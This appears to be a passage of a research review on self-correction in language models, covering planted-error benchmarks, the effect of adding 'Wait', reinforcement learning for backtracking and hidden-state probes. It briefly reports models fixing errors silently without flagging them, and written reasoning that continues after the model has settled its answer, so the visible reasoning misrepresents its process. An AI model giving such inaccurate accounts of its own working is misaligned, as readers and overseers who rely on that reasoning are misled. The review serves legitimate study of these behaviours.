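People also remember the first pass, whereas a model starts the second with only what the researchers show it. If 10 to 15 workers shared the first pass in mathematics about equally, each answered roughly 200 to 300 questions. That practice alone may have made them better at the task by the time they revised. To find out, the researchers would have to ask people to answer again without seeing their first answers, as they asked the models to do, but they report no such test. The quality checks they describe covered only completeness and format, so those checks wouldn't have caught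 a worker who asked a chatbot for help.

A second look can also improve a rating without anyone noticing an error. When Tao and colleagues took a majority vote among several people's first ratings, the error fell from 2.43 to 1.75, which means that much of each person's error was random and tended to cancel out. Someone who rated a review again and chose a number between the two ratings could benefit in the same way. Voting helped the five models less, reducing their error from an average of 1.78 to 1.72, which suggests that they mostly made the same mistakes.

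*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) notes that people who answer a question twice may feel pressure to be consistent, and suggests comparing them with a group that gives only the second, considered answer. If the crowdworkers felt that pressure, they may have kept some answers they doubted, which could have made people seem worse at revising than they are.

It is also unclear how much of the human gain came from self-revision. To calculate agreement among workers, Tao and colleagues combined self-revision with peer-revision in the second pass, which gave them about twice as many answers per question. In the main results, they report one revised score for people without specifying which kind of revision it covers. If it covers both, some workers had the advantage of seeing someone else's answer. The extra answers might also explain why the accuracy of a majority vote among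 people rose from 44.8% to 58.0% on the time questions, while the average person's accuracy rose by less than two points.

The experiment therefore shows that people improved in a setting where these models mostly didn't, but it doesn't show that people were better at finding their own errors. The main models were also old by 2026, and Tao and colleagues tested the two newer ones only on mathematics.

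### Other comparisons with people

No other study compares self-revision this directly, but a few compare related abilities. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 1,729 people online puzzles in which they had to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. People had three attempts and learned after each one only whether it was right. On the harder set, they succeeded 47.8% of the time on the first attempt and 60.2% within two, so the second attempt fixed about 24% of their failures. A system based on GPT-4o went from 38.5% to 42.0%, fixing about 6% of its failures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 19.3% to 20.7%, fixing about 2%.

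LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better than models at correcting themselves after minimal feedback. But the model scores came from a public leaderboard, not from the procedure used with people. The GPT-4o system wrote about 8,000 programs for solving the puzzles and submitted the top three by vote. Its second attempt was therefore already written, not a revision made after learning that the first had failed. For most of the study, the software also stopped people from submitting the same wrong grid twice. Before LeGris and colleagues added that rule, about 8% of wrong second and third attempts repeated an earlier one.

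People may also monitor themselves more when they are struggling. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared records of people's and models' reasoning. People spent 25% of their reasoning on monitoring and managing their own thinking when they ended up wrong, compared with 17% when they ended up right. Models did relatively less checking when they ended up wrong. Most of the increase in people came from remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems", which show awareness of difficulty but don't locate the error.

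*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* asked people and models how confident they were in their answers to trivia questions. People's confidence in a particular answer was almost unrelated to whether it was right. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet did better, though not especially well. The study didn't let anyone revise, but people who judged their answers this poorly would have had little idea which ones to change.

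## Why do models miss errors of their own that they correct in others?

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, people and models both changed other revisers' answers more often than their own. That doesn't show that they were more lenient with their own answers, because the answers themselves also differed. A test for a self-correction blind spot has to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have made it.

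### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. When Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, as if the model had produced it, and let the model continue, the model ended its reply there. When the same words came straight after the question in the user's message, the model objected and gave the answer 2.

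A model that corrects the user's 3 evidently knows enough to correct its own. Tsui's measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, or 57%. It would be zero for a model that did equally well in both conditions.

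Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with an error planted in the working, and 448 harder problems containing real mistakes by a language model. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 41.4%, and its blind spot was larger on the trivial questions than on either set of mathematics problems, so difficulty can't explain why it missed the errors. Results varied widely between models, with Llama 4 Scout correcting almost 98% of the trivial errors in its own replies and Qwen3 14B, with reasoning switched off, correcting 0.4%.

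The blind spot measure is a ratio, so it can be high even for a model that corrects few errors, whether its own or the user's. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

The two conditions also differ in where the error falls in the conversation. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" has completed its reply and would naturally stop, whereas a user's message calls for a response. When responding, the model can also ignore the 3 and work out the sum again. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of where the error falls.

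An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that getting another turn matters a lot to whether a model corrects its own errors. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, replaced its answer with the wrong one, and asked for a final answer. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, even though the conversation presented it as the model's own. It changed its real answers, which were right, only 8.8% of the time. These figures include cases where the model also received advice, which sometimes pointed to the right answer.

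### What sets off a correction

Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In five ordinary collections of these conversations, the typical example contained no correction words, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning examples are much longer, which explains some of the difference. But a model trained on the ordinary collections would still have had few examples of someone starting a wrong answer and then correcting it.

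If models fail to correct themselves because they rarely write such words, adding one should help. Tsui added a single word after the planted error and let the model continue. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers for the models without reasoning training.

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
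| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

The word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower a rate of 64.5% to about 7%. "Wait" doesn't identify the error or supply any mathematics, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections.

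Training had a similar effect. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces did not involve mathematics, yet the share of errors the model fixed in its own answers to grade-school math problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. It had apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering. But part of the fall in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, of which it fixed 55.6% on the same problems, down from 65.2%.

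Tsui also altered the internal activity of two small models. At the last token of a planted error, a model's activity depends on whether the error is in the user's message or its own reply. Tsui averaged this difference over many problems, then used it to shift the models' activity while they processed errors in their own replies. With the strongest shift, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 31.4% of the grade-school errors instead of 1.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B fixed 60.8% instead of 19.0%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting itself, as if it were responding to a user's message.

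The shift restored only part of the models' ability to correct errors, since they fixed 65.2% and 89.5% of the same errors when the errors came from the user. "Wait" hardly moved the models' activity in this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. With reasoning off, Qwen3 14B averaged 11.7% on errors in its own replies. It averaged 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added. So the model could make the corrections with reasoning off, but usually didn't start them unless "Wait" was added.

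Reasoning doesn't remove every bias of this kind. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models overrated failing code they had just written, and that more reasoning didn't consistently help.

### One word, and who adds it

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had already used "Wait" to make a model think for longer. They trained the model on 1,000 reasoning examples. Whenever it tried to finish its chain of thought, their software blocked the ending and added "Wait". In one case, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it rechecked the letters and found three. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the technique raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains levelled off after about six uses, and blocking the ending too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

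These gains are much smaller than those on Tsui's planted errors. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" to four models' ordinary answers, both right and wrong, to the same competition problems. Adding it twice raised accuracy by about three percentage points at most. After the first "Wait", 70–99% of the answers stayed the same, and models often repeated their working. Some alternated between answers. One model first said 9.11 was larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to its original answer after the next.

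Extra reasoning may also do little to help a model that has learned to finish quickly. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes adding "Wait" to the reasoning of a small model trained with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more but didn't regain the benefit that longer reasoning usually brings.

Tsui added "Wait" only where there was an error, so the researcher had already detected it. The word is also a hint, because in ordinary writing it usually comes before an objection. Tsui's results therefore show that models can find and fix an error once something prompts them to check, but not that they can tell when a check is needed.

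The models without reasoning training fixed an average of 18.3% of the grade-school errors without any prompt, but adding a single word raised this to 79.6%. The everyday claim that a model never reconsiders "unless prompted" is therefore partly right about these models. Asking one to check its work often triggers an ability it already has.

A model can also learn to prompt itself by writing "Wait", because the word has the same effect on the next token whether a researcher or the model wrote it. A model that did this after every answer would be checking all its work, like the pupil who re-adds every sum.

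### Corrections that go unannounced

A model can also avoid the consequences of an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 in models' reasoning and kept the cases where the model carried on without correcting them. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the false claim word for word as a user message, a calculator result, or a note in the system's memory.

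In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes made the model significantly more likely to say that the claim was wrong, by 23–93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of 30 false claims in its own reasoning, but rejected 26 when they appeared as notes in memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating a claim inside the model's reasoning barely helped. Qwen2.5 72B didn't explicitly reject any of the false claims even when Chen and colleagues gave it a general warning that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong.

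Yet Llama reached the right final answer on 21 of the 30 problems where it had rejected none of the claims, usually by recalculating without commenting on the earlier number. When the claims appeared as notes in memory, it got 17 right, but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be chance. Silent recalculation doesn't harm someone who reads only the answer, but someone who relies on the working may still use the 96.

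Chen and colleagues conclude that what matters is who appears to have made the claim, and that the word "Wait" is incidental. Their experiment doesn't establish that "Wait" is incidental, because they put it at the start of a user's message. Tsui put it in the model's own reply, where it worked without any change of speaker.

### Errors the model really made

Models usually wouldn't have made the errors that researchers plant. This helps researchers tell whether a model fails to correct an error because nothing prompts it to or because it lacks the knowledge. But it also means the blind spot measured with planted errors is a poor guide to how often models miss the errors they actually make.

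Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made on mathematics and factual questions and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as the user's own errors. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, though some of the successes may have come from re-generation.

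For these models, a missing trigger clearly explains only a small share of the errors they didn't correct. They failed to fix the rest even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, perhaps because they didn't know the answer or misunderstood the question the same way again. The three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of the problems came from mathematics olympiads, so a stronger model might catch more. The test also leaves out errors the models had already corrected while writing, so it doesn't measure how often they correct themselves overall.

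### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to explain the blind spot mathematically in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If h_t is the state at token t, the matrix J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) describes how a small change in one state affects the next. The product of these matrices over all T tokens, F_T, describes the effect over the whole answer.

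The spectral radius of F_T, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. A disturbance that F_T acts on repeatedly eventually dies out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The theorem assumes that the effect of one state on the next is bounded, that F_T has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous one plus some change. The last assumption doesn't describe a transformer well, because each new token starts again at the first layer.

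Even with these assumptions, the mathematics establishes only the conditions under which disturbances grow or fade. It doesn't follow that a growing disturbance makes the model confident in its error and therefore unable to detect it, as the proof claims, since a larger disturbance might be easier to detect. Also, the user's error in the proof is a token in the text, while the model's own error is a disturbance in its state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors consist of the same tokens in the text.

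The theory also says when a word like "Wait" should work. If κ is the strength of the word's effect on the model's state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the word triggers correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The threshold is zero at ρ = 1 and about −0.13 at ρ = 1.31, Petrova and Vejsiu's estimate for Llama 3 8B. So wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, any word with any effect should remove it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" there and check the effect of "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theorem predicts no blind spot. Their derivation also finds that κ must be below the threshold, then reverses the inequality without justification.

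Petrova and Vejsiu report that two ordinary language models had a spectral radius (ρ) above 1 and blind spots of more than 60%, while two reasoning models had a ρ below 1 and blind spots of less than 10%. But reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and almost any of those differences could explain the same four results. They also argue that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct itself. But their argument covers training on error-free examples, whereas Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot by fine-tuning on examples that contained errors and corrections. Training data is therefore a better-supported explanation than spectral radius.

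### The parallel with people

People in the study by Trouche and colleagues also rejected many of their own arguments once they believed that someone else had written them. In both cases, changing the apparent source led to criticism that had been missing. Tsui suggests that models get their blind spot from people, who write and prefer polished answers. If so, models have learned it from the way people tidy up their writing, which may be unrelated to why people defend their own arguments.

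The people in that study had made the errors themselves, whereas most of the evidence on models comes from planted errors. This difference matters because people seem to be less critical of arguments whose conclusions they already accept. A model with "The answer is 3" planted in its reply did not reach that conclusion itself, so its failure to correct it may have more to do with where the words appear.

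The evidence on whether models respond to authorship as people do is mixed. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written some code hardly changed its rating of the code, but the model became more lenient when the code appeared in its own earlier turn. But in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on latitudes, Gemma 3 was reluctant to change an answer it could see, and this reluctance disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. That looks more like the human tendency to favour one's own choices, although Gemma also overreacted to contrary advice, which doesn't fit that tendency.

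In the human study, people who missed the swap also rejected many of their own correct arguments. Tsui planted only errors, so the benchmark can't show whether models are also more likely to reject a correct answer when it comes from someone else.

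## Have reasoning models learned to reconsider without being asked?

Reasoning models write "Wait" without a researcher adding it, sometimes dozens of times in one solution. If they did so at the right moments, researchers wouldn't need to add the word. Researchers disagree about where this behavior comes from and how often it changes an answer.

### How a reward for right answers can teach backtracking

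*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. In rough outline, the model wrote 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gave each solution 1 point if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Nobody graded the working, though the model received an additional reward for keeping it separate from the answer.

The method then compares each solution's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

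A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If A is positive, training makes the tokens in that solution more probable. If A is negative, training makes them less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. Then A is about 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Suppose also that in three of the solutions the model doubted a step and worked it out again, and that two of these three were right. The values of A add up to 2.9 for these three solutions and −2.9 for the other 13. Training therefore makes this kind of rechecking more common in the next batch of solutions, although nobody showed the model an example of it or designed the reward to detect it. DeepSeek repeated the procedure for 10,400 steps.

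This method can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes shows. If all 16 solutions are wrong, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward is also the same whether a second look corrected the answer or changed nothing, as long as the final answer is right.

### From revising on request to revising unasked

Google DeepMind had already tried to train models to revise their answers when asked. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of training Gemini 1.5 Flash to do this on competition mathematics. The table gives percentages of all problems.

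| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

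Examples of successful revisions didn't teach the model when to revise, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. When the examples also included right answers that stayed the same, the model learned to leave every answer unchanged.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a similar way. A model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The reward did not favor correction, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

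SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, avoids this by training in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by perfecting its first attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The model gets extra reward for fixing an error and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After training, it fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. But it still revised only because an instruction told it that its solution might contain an error.

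OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month the SCoRe paper appeared. o1 wrote a long chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI said reinforcement learning had taught it to recognise and correct its mistakes. But OpenAI hid the full chain of thought from users and published few details of the training, so outsiders couldn't check what the training had taught it.

DeepSeek published much more about R1-Zero in January 2025. R1-Zero started as a base model, a network trained to continue text but not further trained to answer questions. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its solutions grew longer, and it began to write "wait" much more often. An intermediate version interrupted one solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and again began by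 squaring both sides. The example shows that the model reconsidered without being asked, but not whether this helped, because DeepSeek printed only part of the solution.

R1, the version DeepSeek intended for general use, also learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before its reinforcement learning. Those examples may partly explain its high rate of recovery from planted errors.

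### Where the habit came from

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which R1-Zero started, already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" in some of its solutions before the reinforcement learning that seemed to have created the "aha moment." *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this from a test on 500 mathematics problems. In a solution about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reconsidered more often, but this didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

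Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in DeepSeek's training method that could explain some of the growth in length. The method divides the reward or penalty for a solution by the number of tokens in it. A wrong solution of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens, which encourages the model to write more when it is wrong. Longer solutions alone are not evidence that a model has learned to check its work.

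Researchers often use the word "wait" as a sign of reconsideration. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" made up about 97% of the reflections that a keyword search detected in R1's output. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word in 18 open models that had gone straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. The base models almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 43 percentage points during reinforcement learning, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never used the word.

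Models that do write "wait" mostly learned it from text. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training on text. The rate rose to about 4 after a training stage that included written-out reasoning, and to about 13 after reinforcement learning. Nobody had to demonstrate reconsideration during the reinforcement learning, but the model had already been trained on many demonstrations of it.

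Reinforcement learning can also stop a model from writing "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", then trained it with reinforcement learning. By the end, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word evidently wasn't helping this model much. But a model can recheck its work without writing "wait", and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their counts miss this.

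Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at behaviour instead of a single word. They trained two small models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at a similar level, but after identical reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%. Even before this training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

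To test whether these habits explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Llama therefore seems to have needed the habit of checking and backtracking before it could learn, through reinforcement learning, to use that habit successfully.

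These results fit with those of Kou and colleagues if the value of backtracking depends on the task. Countdown requires trying combinations and discarding most of them, whereas many mathematics problems have a standard method. Later in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failures and just tried one combination after another, so counting the word "wait" would miss this kind of backtracking.

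### Planted errors and real ones

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so it would be useful if developers could teach self-correction with prepared examples instead. Tsui reduced the blind spot this way, but measured the improvement on errors the model hadn't made itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether such training carries over to errors that arise naturally.

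Researchers trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by a statement that the writer had made a mistake, and then by the correct step. The training rewarded the models for predicting the statement and the correction, but not the error.

The models learned to correct planted errors much better than natural ones. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 announced a mistake after 94% of planted errors, but after only 8% of errors by a twin model trained on clean solutions. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the twin's errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. The training raised accuracy in multiplication by less than five percentage points, and in Sudoku by about ten points for two models and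 not at all for the third.

The planted errors were realistic. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, they reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The difference may lie in where the errors occur. A planted error can land on a step the model would have got right, while a natural error occurs where the model accepts a wrong step as right, and it may accept that step again when it checks.

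Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because models learn from their own errors. Kumar and colleagues had similarly found that supervised training made a model better at correcting the errors it made before training, but worse at correcting those it made afterwards. But Wu and colleagues didn't train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison. Their models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might generalise better.

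Supervised training can help if it uses the model's own failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems and cut off each failed solution halfway. The model wrote five new continuations for each, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%, so learning from failed attempts accounts for at most 2.8 points of the gain.

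The first half of a failed solution may not contain an error, so some of those examples may have taught the model nothing about recovery. The model had also learned from R1's reasoning beforehand. Even so, the result suggests that the source of the errors matters at least as much as the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

### Whether models check at the right moments

A model that writes "wait" without being asked to reconsider may be doing so at random, not because it noticed an error. Kou and colleagues tested this by having OLMo-3 continue both the correct opening steps of a solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recording whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

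Nobody told the model to look for an error, so something in its own processing must have responded to the error. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at distinguishing faulty from correct work. But this improvement depends on the training. In versions of OLMo-3 that had first learned from written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning hardly changed how reliably "wait" and similar words marked errors.

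Even the improved model often flagged correct work as wrong. If one passage in ten contained an error, about three quarters of the passages it flagged would be correct, because correct passages would be so much more common. We should therefore expect a reasoning model to find nothing wrong most times it rechecks its work, even if it is good at noticing errors, just as proofreaders spend most of their time on sentences that turn out to be fine.

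The test doesn't show whether OLMo-3 then corrected the error. R1 and the reasoning models that Tsui tested usually reached the right answer after a planted error, but the experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors may be harder to correct.

### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how eight reasoning models reconsider their answers in ordinary work, with no planted errors. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model to five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that proposed an answer, and people who checked a sample of 100 solutions judged 94% of the marks correct. Those 100 solutions contained 426 proposed answers, so the models reached an answer about four times on average before replying.

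When the models reconsidered an answer, they confirmed it more than 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The share of second looks that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. Depending on the model, 16.8–47.8% of tokens came after the first proposed answer, but they raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where they made more errors.

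The gains are small partly because the models were often right the first time. When Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it proposed an answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%. When it continued, its accuracy was 84.7%, so continuing fixed about a fifth of its errors on balance. On the easiest set, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4%, a net correction of more than half of the errors. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the program that stopped the model could mistake an intermediate result for an answer. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, people who revised their mathematics answers fixed about 29% of their errors on balance, although the task and conditions were different.

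Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of two models' first proposed answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the gain from later reconsideration by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Supervised training on examples with more reconsideration also mostly improved the first answer. The models got no better at fixing errors when the share of examples in which reconsideration fixed an error rose from 0 to 100%.

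The study's main limit is that it counts only reconsideration after a complete answer. If a model drops a carry on the third line of its working and corrects it on the fifth before reaching the right answer, the study records no correction. The improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning may therefore include better repairs along the way. The two-response studies of people have the same limit. They found that most people who end up right were right the first time, but they couldn't count the slips that people caught before giving their first answer.

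### Whether "aha" passages do any work

Some studies also cover changes of approach before the first answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They used GPT-4o to identify solutions in which a model had abandoned one approach for another. It flagged about 6% of solutions, and these were usually less accurate than the rest. On mathematics, the larger Qwen model was right 28.2% of the time when it changed its approach and 66.1% when it didn't.

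The difficulty of the problems can't fully explain this. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared solutions to the same mathematics problem, the smaller Qwen model was still about eight percentage points less likely to be right if it had changed its approach. They conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

That conclusion is too strong. Even on a single problem, a model is more likely to change its approach when an attempt is going badly, so the comparison doesn't show whether those attempts would have done even worse without the change. These models were also weak examples of learned reasoning, since training had raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%. The researchers tested R1 too, but in their set-up it solved only about half of a set of problems on which leading reasoning models score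 above 95%.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did run an experiment on reconsideration that they prompted. When they gave the smaller Qwen model a second attempt with an instruction to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It fixed about 51,000 answers and spoiled about 24,000, out of 320,000. Some of this gain may come from re-generation, and it doesn't show whether the changes that the model made unprompted were useful.

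*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B with their internal activity to find out whether "aha" passages reflect a real change. On easy factual questions, the researchers could often read the final answer from a model's activity long before the text revealed it. The model had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as though it had not. On hard science questions, the answer formed much more gradually.

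Backtracking and "aha" passages occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal activity showed a large shift from one answer to another, so they are probably more than an imitation of how people write when they change their minds. But this only links a passage to a shift somewhere in the same response. It doesn't establish that writing "wait" caused the shift, since the model may have changed its answer first and written the passage afterwards.

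*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses cause more directly by estimating how much each written step affects the final answer. Only a small share of steps had much influence, and many were "decorative". In the experiments by He and colleagues, however, erasing the whole chain of thought reduced accuracy by more than 50 points. Both results can be true if the steps overlap. If someone adds up a column twice and gets the same total, they can lose either sum without changing the answer, but not both. The estimates are also approximate and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

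A second look that confirms a right answer can't improve it, so a test of causal influence will tend to classify the check as decorative. The check can still be worth doing, because nobody knows in advance which checks will find an error. But when a model has already settled on the answer to an easy question, several more paragraphs of checking are mostly waste. Boppana and colleagues cut token use by up to 80% on easy questions by stopping the models early, with similar accuracy.

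### Which parts of the everyday claim are now false

Some AI systems have reconsidered their work without being prompted since at least January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1-Zero and R1. Both models did so in response to a plain question. *SRPO* (2025) describes another model trained with reinforcement learning that solved a mathematics problem and then, without being asked, wrote a program to check the result. OLMo-3 reconsidered more often when the working contained an error than when it did not, so its reconsideration is at least partly a reaction to errors.

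The eight reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied, including R1 and GPT-OSS 20B, usually returned to their answer several times before replying. So "answers once" is also wrong for reasoning models if it means that they consider only one answer, though it still fits models that answer immediately.

Reasoning models fix some errors after they reach an answer, but the great majority of their rechecks leave the answer unchanged. Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from better first answers, and nobody has measured how much of that gain comes from corrections the models make before reaching those answers.

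Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models that outsiders can examine. Stronger models don't necessarily write "wait" more often. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model that Kou and colleagues tested, solved 96.4% of a standard set of mathematics problems but wrote the word about once every 1,100 tokens, much less often than OLMo-3 did after reinforcement learning. The rate also varies with the task. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 17 times per 1,000 tokens on grade-school mathematics, but only 0.2 times per 1,000 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with worked examples in the prompt.

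## Do models have an inner signal of error, or only words of doubt?

OLMo-3's tendency to write "wait" after errors suggests that it has some inner signal of error, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc deny that models monitor their errors. Researchers have looked for an error signal in models' internal activity, checked whether models act on it, and asked models about their own internal states. These tests can give different results, because a model could have the signal without using it, or use it without being able to report it.

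### Reading correctness from a network's activity

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers collect thousands of a model's answers, label each one right or wrong, and record the hidden states that went with it. The probe learns which patterns accompany right answers, and the researchers then test it on new questions.

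Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of two small Qwen3 reasoning models as they solved hard mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

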